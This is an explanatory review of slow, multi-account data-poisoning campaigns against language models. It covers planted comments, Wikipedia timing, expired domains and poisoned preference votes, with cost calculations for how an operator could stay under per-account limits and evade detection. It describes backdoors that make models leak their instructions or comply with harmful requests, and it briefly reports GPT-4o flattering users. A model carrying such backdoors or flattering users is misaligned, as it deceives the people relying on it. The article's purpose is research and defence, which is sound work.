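# Slow data poisoning across many accounts, and how it might be detected early

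## What slow poisoning through many accounts is

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are vulnerable because strangers produce much of their training data, including web pages, encyclopedia articles, code, and users' ratings of chatbot answers. In a slow poisoning *campaign*, one operator uses many accounts over weeks, months or years and adds so little through each that no single contribution looks wrong. An *account* here means any identity used to contribute data, whether it belongs to a commenter, an editor, a chatbot user, a paid rater or a programmer.

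*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from *model poisoning*, in which the attacker changes the training procedure and hands over a compromised model. The operator of a slow poisoning campaign only supplies data. The victim collects it and trains on it using its own methods, so the attack's effect depends on what happens to each contribution after an account submits it. Two honest contributions illustrate this process.

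### One comment

Suppose a woman leaves a two-sentence comment on a blog post about water filters, saying that a certain brand's cartridge lasted her a year. The blog's software adds the comment to the page's source text. Later, a crawler, which is a program that copies web pages in bulk, fetches the page for Common Crawl. Many developers take most of their training text from this public archive.

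The next steps are usually a trade secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team took 104 Common Crawl releases, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, and stripped the pages down to plain text. That gave 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules then removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier gave each remaining document a topic and a quality score, and the team favored higher-scoring text in its final mix. In one curve from the paper, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

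The mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on a large body of text, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The woman's comment contributes a few dozen predictions. The Olmo team followed pretraining with a shorter round on 100 billion hand-picked tokens and then with *post-training*, which uses examples and preferences to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The comment does not come up again, so any trace it left in the weights has to last through all the later training.

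Most planted comments never reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many do by swapping planted text into saved copies of real pages and running the pages through the Olmo 3 filters. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed filtering. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% (the paper's introduction has 0.15%). This is the *inclusion probability*, the chance that an item an attacker tries to plant ends up in the final training set.

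Very little of that loss happens because the filters detect the poison. They score whole pages, so a comment is kept or dropped with the page it appears on. The rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% overall. Pages with their natural comments left in place survived at a rate of 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. However, their estimate is based on one open pipeline, and the large laboratories may crawl and filter differently. Some sites also have protections against automated posting that are not visible in a saved page.

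### One thumbs-up

The same woman asks a chatbot which filter to buy, likes the answer and presses the thumbs-up. The company can now store the conversation with her vote. Such votes are one form of *preference data*, records of which answers people liked better. Companies differ in how directly they use these votes to adjust a model's weights.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a 2025 notice about a model that had begun flattering users, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among the signals the company uses to train its models. In a longer account, OpenAI explained that its 25 April update had added a reward signal based on those votes. A reward is a score the training program uses to measure how good an answer was. No attacker was involved, but OpenAI's early assessment, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal.

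Meta's route has one more step, a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a second model that predicts whether an answer will earn a "Love" reaction from users of the Meta AI chatbot. Researchers trained it on a million examples built from those reactions, then trained the assistant towards answers that it scored highly. They tried a light safety filter on the examples, saw only marginal gains and did no major filtering. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) took a more cautious approach. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so the team kept models of user votes out of direct training and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. A vote can still affect the assistant's weights, because the ranking helps decide which answers it learns from.

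### The terms, with an attacker added

Now suppose the maker of the water filter hires a contractor to make future chatbots recommend it. The contractor posts comments praising the filter under hundreds of blog posts. This is data poisoning because the comments are written for the crawlers that collect training data, not for the blogs' readers.

If it works, the model speaks well of the brand to anyone who asks about water filters. This is a *planted bias*, a shift in what a model says or prefers on a subject, which appears without any special input. Graf and colleagues tested for this with pairs of rivals such as Citroen and Renault. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular *trigger* is in the input. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote normal English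 until a set phrase appeared, then switched to German. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. Testers can see a planted bias without a trigger, but it looks like an opinion the model might have learned from unpoisoned data.

If 65 of the contractor's comments end up in a corpus of a billion documents, the *poison count* is 65 and the *poison rate*, the poisoned share of the data, is 0.0000065%. The same count is a lower rate in a larger corpus. The 250 documents that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments were 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. Whether success depends on the count or the rate matters a lot to an attacker, who can raise the count over time but can't control the size of the corpus.

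Finally, the contractor posts under forty names that pass for forty customers. These are *Sybil accounts*, which look independent but have one operator. Forty real customers who agree to praise the filter are not Sybils, even if their comments look much the same to an outsider. This distinction matters in practice because some people now resist AI training openly and in groups. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit communities centered on the debate over AI and found that data poisoning made up 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that members discussed or reported.

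### Why the usual checks miss it

Spreading a campaign over many accounts defeats checks on individual accounts. A site can limit how often one account posts, or ban an account that repeats itself, but if forty accounts each post one comment a week, each looks like an ordinary user who rarely posts.

The campaign is also spread over time, which helps it avoid setting off alarms based on volume. These alarms compare new activity with a *baseline*, the record of normal activity. A thousand comments about one water filter in a weekend would set off such an alarm, but ten a week for two years may not. If the monitor keeps updating its baseline, the campaign's own comments gradually become part of it.

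Each item is also plausible on its own, so a filter or reviewer that checks items one at a time finds nothing to reject. Zhang and colleagues examined the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers deliberately faulty text and code. They found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public curation pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real source code. The pipeline selected documents by format and did not check whether they were correct. Running faulty code can reveal the fault, but a comment that a cartridge lasted a year cannot be tested that way. The comment may even be true, because the deception is in making it look as if forty people said so independently.

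Researchers often call this kind of poison "stealthy", but Fendley and colleagues point out that the word has been used in two senses, for poison that is hard to recognise and for poison that makes up a small share of the data. A campaign tries to be stealthy in both senses. The relations between its items are harder to hide, such as the same claim arriving through accounts that behave alike, but checks on single items or single accounts don't examine these relations.

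### Counting the poison

The size of a campaign follows from simple accounting:

**poisoned items = accounts × attempts per account per week × weeks × inclusion probability**

The contractor's 65 comments come from this equation. With round numbers chosen only for illustration, 100 accounts that each make 10 attempts a week for 50 weeks produce 50,000 attempts. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, about 65 of them reach the training set. Graf and colleagues instead calculate how many attempts an attacker needs, which is *n*/*p* for *n* poisoned documents and an inclusion probability of *p*.

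Because the factors multiply, an attacker with twice as many accounts can post half as often from each and get the same yield, which is how a campaign stays under per-account limits. A defender can halve the yield by halving any one factor. Identity checks can reduce the number of accounts, posting limits the attempts, early detection the weeks, and filtering the inclusion probability.

The last factor, the inclusion probability, depends on what is being counted. Graf and colleagues' 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the crawl, and its first component is the 3.4% of pages that have comments at all. For a page already known to have comments, the remaining two components give about 4% (again simple arithmetic on their figures), roughly thirty times as much, though not every such page will accept a stranger's post. A defender who counts only comments actually posted but uses 0.13%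 in the identity will underestimate the poison about thirtyfold. For votes, the inclusion probability is the chance that a stored vote enters the training data, which depends on how the company samples its logs.

The identity also treats attempts as independent, which is not quite true. Two comments on one page add only one document, blocking a website removes everything planted there, and a document with a high quality score may be repeated several times in training. The result is accurate only to about an order of magnitude, which is enough to compare campaigns and defences.

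### Timestamps and training order

A two-year poisoning campaign doesn't necessarily reach the model slowly, because developers usually shuffle a pretraining corpus before they train on it. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) traces this habit to classical statistics, where random order makes the proofs tractable. After shuffling, a comment from the first week of a campaign is as likely to come late in training as one from the last week. Souly and colleagues likewise scattered the poisoned documents uniformly at random in their main experiments. If the same documents pass the filters, the training data is the same whether they were posted over two years or in one afternoon.

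Timestamps record the slow pace of the poisoning, showing when a comment was posted, when an account first appeared, and when a crawler first saw the changed page. Some of these dates never reach the finished corpus. When the Olmo team found a cluster of near-identical documents, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a defender who wants to know when a sentence entered a page has to go back to the raw crawls. Some models are also trained on text in rough date order instead of shuffled text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained first on text up to December 1999 and then on later text added in steps.

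When developers instead update a model repeatedly from user data, the poison reaches the model as accounts submit it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes models that developers repeatedly retrain on new batches of feedback. The software company Cursor has shortened the time between user interactions and a new version of its coding model, Composer, to about five hours.

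This changes how much the timing of an alarm matters. With a shuffled corpus, a defender can search the whole history until training begins, and an alarm on the last day before then is as useful as one on the first. An alarm after pretraining, however, may mean starting again from scratch. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a campaign to the first justified alarm. With a five-hour cycle, a delay of one week means that more than thirty versions of the model come out before the alarm. But the defender and the operator may both see the poison's effect while the campaign is still running.

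### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether such campaigns work. Those who think they do rely largely on Souly and colleagues' finding that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus, so a bigger corpus offers no protection. Skeptics argue that poisoned documents are unlikely to be included in the training data and that later training on clean data weakens their effect. Graf and colleagues' results support both sides, since the planted preferences were clear after pretraining but had largely faded from their bigger models after post-training.

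The other dispute is about where a defender should look. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the established defences by stage: removing suspicious samples before training, limiting their influence during training, and testing the model or its inputs afterwards. All of these examine data or models rather than accounts, yet the accounts are where one operator's campaign differs most from the same words written by forty strangers. With web comments, however, the blog or its hosting platform holds the account records and the laboratory that trains the model sees only the text, so Graf and colleagues give separate remedies for platforms and for data pipelines. With votes on a chatbot's answers, the company that trains the model can also hold the account records.

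## The case that scattered web content can poison a model

Until 2023, most researchers who studied poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data, and they studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set. They found two cheap ways, neither of which needed many accounts or much time. These attacks matter for slow campaigns mainly because the defenses that stop them do little against an attacker who can wait.

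### Two quick ways in

An attacker could poison datasets of captioned images by buying expired web domains. These datasets are too large and legally awkward to distribute as files, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the domains expire when their owners stop paying, and a new owner controls what later downloads receive from them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions. To test the effect of a small change, they trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, on their own machines. This made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains, served nothing from them, and logged more than 800 downloads in six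 months that they could have poisoned.

The other attack used Wikipedia. Developers who want its text use a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before it was reverted. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit records to estimate that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The share was higher for most of the other languages they studied, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that editing limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

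They also checked whether anyone had already used the domain trick by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed too. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. This is reassuring about lapsed domains, but the search did not cover planted text, so it is not evidence about propaganda networks.

Both vulnerabilities have fixes. Six of the datasets now come with a hash of each image, a digital fingerprint that lets the downloading program reject any image that has changed. However, this check also rejects harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 collection, only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Sites had altered the rest, often just by resizing or re-encoding them. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy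 back long enough to include trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

These repairs assume either that a good earlier version exists or that a moderator will soon spot the bad one. Carlini and colleagues say the second assumption fails if an attacker makes changes over time that look valid to human reviewers. Sybil accounts that restore reverted edits also weaken it. Common Crawl is harder to protect than either, because it has no trusted original and no moderator, and a page may legitimately change by any amount between two visits. For this case they suggest consensus, in which a developer trusts an item only if many different websites carry it. This is a weak remedy against a campaign of many accounts, because such a campaign tries to fake that agreement.

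### From poisoned data to a poisoned chatbot

Getting text into a corpus achieves nothing if later training removes its effect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this from end to end, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (a different Zhang studied anti-AI communities on Reddit). They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison scattered at random. They then turned the models into chatbots using *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate good answers, followed by *direct preference optimization*, which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

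They tried four kinds of poison, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or comply with a harmful request when the trigger appeared. The fourth was a planted bias, for which they wrote comparisons between 50 pairs of rival products and 50 pairs of facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. For the facts, the poisoned text always gave the wrong answer.

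Three of the four attacks survived the chatbot training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts when the trigger was present, and the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on the same measure when it was absent. Poisoned models above a billion parameters leaked more of their instructions than clean models under a hand-written extraction attack. The planted biases also persisted on questions that Zhang and colleagues had kept out of the poisoned data. Only the harmful-compliance backdoor failed. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggest that this behaviour takes more examples to learn than the others.

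They then lowered the rate for the gibberish backdoor alone, by a factor of ten at a time. At 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, it still worked after post-training.

Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus takes 100 million tokens if the corpus has 100 billion, and a billion if it has a trillion. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison that much through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo models, and if 6.5% of it was open to tampering, the attacker could reach about 0.27% of the whole. The argument is much weaker for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, where Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents. That figure is a share of documents and the older one a share of tokens, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but Wikipedia's share has clearly fallen. The poisoned models were also far from finished, with only about 5% of a full OLMo training run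 each, and all the poison was written as chat transcripts, which few ordinary web pages resemble.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues suspected that the poison needed to attack a model shouldn't be measured as a percentage of its training data. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage means more poisoned text and makes them look harder to poison. The extra clean data might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, and the two effects could cancel out.

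To find out, they trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and trained each version three times with different random seeds. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a long run of random tokens.

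They measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, although the 13-billion-parameter model had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the backdoor failed in every model. The timing also suggested that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training text. This was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, where models of every size learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after reading about the same number of them.

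Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between, so the true threshold may be lower than 250. Their result roughly agrees with the earlier study. The lowest poisoning rate at which Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly survived works out to a million tokens, and the next rate down to 100,000. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their attack succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. The agreement is only rough because the two teams used different poison and tested at different stages of training, but it suggests that the finding does not depend on one laboratory's set-up.

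### Spacing, order and forgetting

The threat from a slow campaign depends partly on whether thinly spread poison affects a model less than concentrated poison. Souly and colleagues tested this with the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained open model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, with poison in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch. The poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that contained it.

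The model needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they arrived in every batch or in every fifth batch. Packing more poison into each batch raised the number needed. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model has to go through a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text. A hundred poisoned examples produce only one adjustment if they are all in the same batch, but a hundred adjustments if they are spread over a hundred batches.

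If that is right, diluting the poison with clean data doesn't protect the model. The attacker doesn't have to spread the poison out either, because shuffling the corpus does that. For example, with batches the size of Pythia's (about two million tokens), if 250 poisoned documents were scattered through 260 billion tokens, one would appear about every 500 batches. Poison spread this thinly worked in the main experiments.

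When Souly and colleagues trained a backdoored Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. Three backdoors that had all started near 100% faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers decline to draw a rule from only three cases. A fresh backdoor sometimes also fired on phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected these misfires while the backdoor itself remained, so poison from early in training leaves fewer accidental clues for someone testing the finished model.

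The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on whether the full dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% across the same range of dataset sizes. The number needed also depended on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

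The order of the data mattered more here than in pretraining. Poison spread evenly through the fine-tuning data worked best, and this is also the least conspicuous pattern. Poison placed only at the start mostly failed, because the clean examples after it erased the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there was enough of it, but not when the learning rate shrank towards the end of the run, as it does under many training schedules. The experiments covered single training runs and did not test a model that its developer keeps updating from new data.

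### What the 250 figure leaves open

Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors, and they say that more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent acting maliciously in particular circumstances, may need more data. They also did not put their models through realistic post-training. Instead, they imitated it on a small scale by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia.

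That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the corrective examples addressed the very behaviour that the poison had planted. Training a model to refuse harmful requests similarly counters a backdoor for harmful compliance, which may be why Zhang and colleagues saw that backdoor vanish. But standard training does not teach a model to avoid favouring one brand of water filter.

Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters. It argues that attackers have always been limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text they control into the training set, rather than by the number of documents they need. Someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

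### Comment sections as a way in

Earlier work had relied on known targets such as Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues wanted a route into training data through the ordinary web that did not require knowing which pages a laboratory would use. Public comment sections fit that description, and people who run propaganda campaigns already have the tools to post in them in bulk.

The team estimated the inclusion probability of about 0.13% by simulation, because live posting could have harmed real sites. The planted questions and answers averaged 37.5 words and replaced real comments on pages from a late 2025 crawl. To check that a posted comment ends up in a page's text, the team set up a private copy of WordPress, the most common blogging software, and commented on it.

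The weakest step in the estimate is the first, the 3.4% of pages that have comments, because a stranger cannot post on all of them. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 pages with comments and found that 84,429, or about 23%, would accept a post from someone without an account. An operator with accounts can reach more pages, but how many more is unknown.

The remaining steps, text extraction and filtering, seem harder to get past. The team had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive, as one would expect from filters that score whole pages.

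They also tried a second route, automated advertising, which lets anyone with a budget place content on other people's pages. It failed because the text that advertisers show to readers did not reach the corpus. Of more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. Loading 10,000 pages in a real browser did not help. Most advertisements appeared inside sealed frames whose text never becomes part of the page, and the little text outside those frames came from the advertising systems, not from advertisers.

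Some developers now also have a language model rephrase web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how well Zhang and colleagues' four kinds of poison survive this rewriting. Claims that one brand beats another survived in 65.3% of documents, gibberish in 1.2%, and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. For the harmful-compliance poison, the harmful content often survived, but the trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents.

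The evidence that a small, fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model comes from backdoors, and rewriting almost completely destroys the gibberish kind. Planted claims survive rewriting fairly well, but nobody has shown that a small, fixed number of documents is enough to plant them.

### What planted comments did to models

To test whether comments included in pretraining data would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. For each of three pairs of rival companies (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they drew 40 short texts favouring one side and mixed them into pretraining at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. They then instruction-tuned every model with supervised fine-tuning on clean requests and answers.

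In each of 20 held-out comparisons per pair, the team checked whether the model gave a sentence favouring the planted side a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows the increase over that rate, in percentage points, for poison written as a chat transcript.

| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
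|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, poisoning clearly shifted models of every size toward the planted side. At the highest poisoning rate, the largest model chose that side in more than 70% of comparisons, up from about half. Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift, especially in bigger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. With so few test questions, a remaining shift of two or three percentage points could be noise.

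The format of the poison affected how well its effect survived tuning. Graf and colleagues repeated the 0.1% runs, replacing the transcripts first with plain questions and answers, then with unlabelled text, which reads like a real comment and would be the hardest to filter out. All three formats shifted the models about equally before tuning. Afterwards, the largest model kept a shift of 2.6 points from the transcripts and 2.2 from the questions and answers, but the unlabelled comments left it 0.3 points below the clean version.

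Zhang and colleagues had found that planted biases survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the two studies conflict. The amount of poison doesn't obviously explain the difference, because at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' largest model saw about 52 million poisoned tokens, compared with 100 million in the earlier study. Format may be part of the reason, since Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison in the chat layouts of five existing model families, which may have tied the bias more closely to the way a chatbot answers. The two teams also used different data for post-training. Nobody has yet run both recipes side by side, so the evidence that planted biases survive in a finished chatbot still comes mainly from poison that doesn't look like ordinary web text.

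### What a campaign would cost

Combining the published figures from the two newest studies suggests that each account would need to post very little. This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of either team. If 250 documents are enough and 0.13% of attempts succeed, the attacker needs about 192,000 attempts. Spread over 500 accounts and two years, that is 3.7 a week from each account, which is less than many honest commenters post. Graf and colleagues put the requirement at between 100,000 and a million pages.

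But the two studies measure different things. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents held 1,680 tokens each, most of them gibberish, while a comment of 37.5 words holds about 50. If the effect on a model depends on the amount of poisoned text rather than the number of pages containing it, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match 250 documents.

For a planted bias, the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tried on their largest model was 0.001% of 52 billion tokens, or 520,000 tokens. That is roughly 10,000 comments, and an attacker would need about 8 million attempts to get that many included.

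| What has to be included | Attempts on random pages | Attempts per account per week | Comments actually posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 items, whatever their length | 192,000 | 3.7 | 6,300 |
| 8,400 comments (as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents) | 6.5 million | 124 | 210,000 |
| 10,400 comments (Graf and colleagues' lowest rate, largest model) | 8 million | 154 | 260,000 |

The third column assumes 500 accounts over 104 weeks. At 154 attempts a week, each account no longer looks like a casual reader, and the operator would need about 21,000 accounts to bring the rate back down to 3.7. The campaign in the first row could go unnoticed among ordinary users, but the one in the last row is a large operation that has to keep going for two years.

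However, the last column shows how little of this activity would be visible on a website. Most attempts on random pages fail because the page has no comments, so they leave nothing for a moderator to find. On pages that do have comments, about 4% of planted items get through, so planting the bias takes about 260,000 posted comments, or about five a week from each of the 500 accounts. This estimate favors the attacker because it assumes that every page with comments accepts the post.

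The experiment behind the last row was generous to the attacker in another way. It used only 40 texts for each pair of rivals, so each text must have been repeated about 260 times to fill 520,000 tokens. Real comments that repeat so exactly would be easy to catch, and no one has measured whether 10,000 differently worded comments would shift a model more or less. The attacker's gain would also be small, since the shift in this run fell from 11.2 points before instruction tuning to 2.3 after it.

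### Whether planted biases follow count or rate

All of these costs are for a corpus of a certain size, and researchers have not settled what happens to a planted bias as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues showed that the success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results cannot separate the effect of number from that of share. Graf and colleagues fixed the share, so their bigger models, which had bigger corpora, also received more poison.

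Their results hint that the amount of poison matters, not just the rate. At 0.001%, the shift before instruction tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which would be odd if the rate alone determined it. The pattern is clearer in runs with similar amounts of poison (calculated from their figures). The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both saw between 260,000 and 285,000 tokens of poison, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those rates, they shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. In both comparisons the rates differ tenfold but the shifts are similar, as they would be if the count were what mattered. However, the bigger model may simply learn more from each example, and the pattern disappears after instruction tuning.

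Planted biases may also behave differently from backdoors. A backdoor's trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so clean text doesn't contradict the poisoned examples. But honest people do write about Citroen and Renault, and a model also learns from their text, which can weaken a planted preference. The effect of the poisoned comments may therefore depend on their share of the text on that subject, rather than on their number or their share of the whole corpus. An obscure brand of water filter would then be a much easier target than a carmaker. Graf and colleagues make the related point that an attacker can more easily saturate a language with less text online, so developers of models for smaller languages face a greater risk.

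The Olmo 3 mix has 5.9 trillion tokens. If a planted bias depends on the number of poisoned comments, about 10,000 included comments would still be enough, and the attacker would still need about 8 million attempts. If it depends on their share of the training data, 0.001% of the mix is 59 million tokens, which means 1.2 million included comments and roughly 900 million attempts.

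## The case that user feedback and fine-tuning data are the weaker point

A chatbot rating goes straight to the company that trains the model, while a planted web comment has to survive crawling and filtering and then make a difference among trillions of other tokens. The dataset the rating may join is also far smaller, so a single false comparison weighs far more than a single planted comment. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) counts 42,537 comparisons in the public Anthropic dataset that much of this research uses. The Olmo team still had 9.7 billion web documents after removing duplicates.

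Companies also repeat this later training often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. An operator who misses one round can try again in the next.

Ordinary users supply some of this data by chatting and voting. Paid annotators supply more by writing prompts and example answers and by ranking the model's replies. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that developers increasingly outsource this work.

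### What the companies may train on

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, the company may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and does not train on business customers' data by default. If a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out.

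In 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats, and it keeps the data for five years if they agree (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). If a user rates a conversation, Anthropic also stores it for up to five years and may train on it (*Is my data used for model training?*). This also applies to business customers, whose data Anthropic does not otherwise train on.

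Google lets users of its Gemini app choose whether it uses their chats to improve its models. Feedback is again an exception, according to the copy of Google's privacy notice on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

At all three companies, then, a conversation that would otherwise be left out of training can be included if the user rates it. But these policies only set out what the companies may do. Outsiders mostly don't know how many rated conversations the companies train on or how much weight each one gets.

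Anthropic's policy is to remove the link between a rating and the user's ID before using the rating. This protects privacy, but it probably means that any search for coordinated accounts has to happen before the ratings reach the people who train the model.

### How votes become a reward

Developers usually turn comparisons into a reward with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

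**P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

If the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%. A reward model learns to produce these scores. Training adjusts its weights to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people recorded.

When many people compare the same two answers, A and B, the fit is best if the predicted chance of A winning equals A's share of the votes. The gap between the two scores is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

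Suppose 600 people prefer answer A and 400 prefer answer B. The reward gap is ln(600/400), or 0.41. If an operator adds 100 false votes for B, the gap falls to ln(600/500), or 0.18, but A still wins. If only 20 people have compared the answers and they split 12 to 8, the gap is again 0.41, but five false votes for B change the split to 12 to 13 and the gap to −0.08, so the reward now favours B.

These gaps look small, but training can amplify them. Developers penalise an assistant for moving too far from its starting point, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, training to the optimum multiplies the odds that the assistant gives answer A instead of B by e^(gap/β). Pathmanathan and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in most of their experiments, which would give these results for the invented votes:

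| Votes for A | Votes for B | Reward gap | Odds of A over B multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 0.41 | 58 |
| 600 | 500 | 0.18 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.41 | 58 |
| 12 | 13 | −0.08 | 0.45 |

Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the effect is in the predicted direction. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning became more effective as they lowered β.

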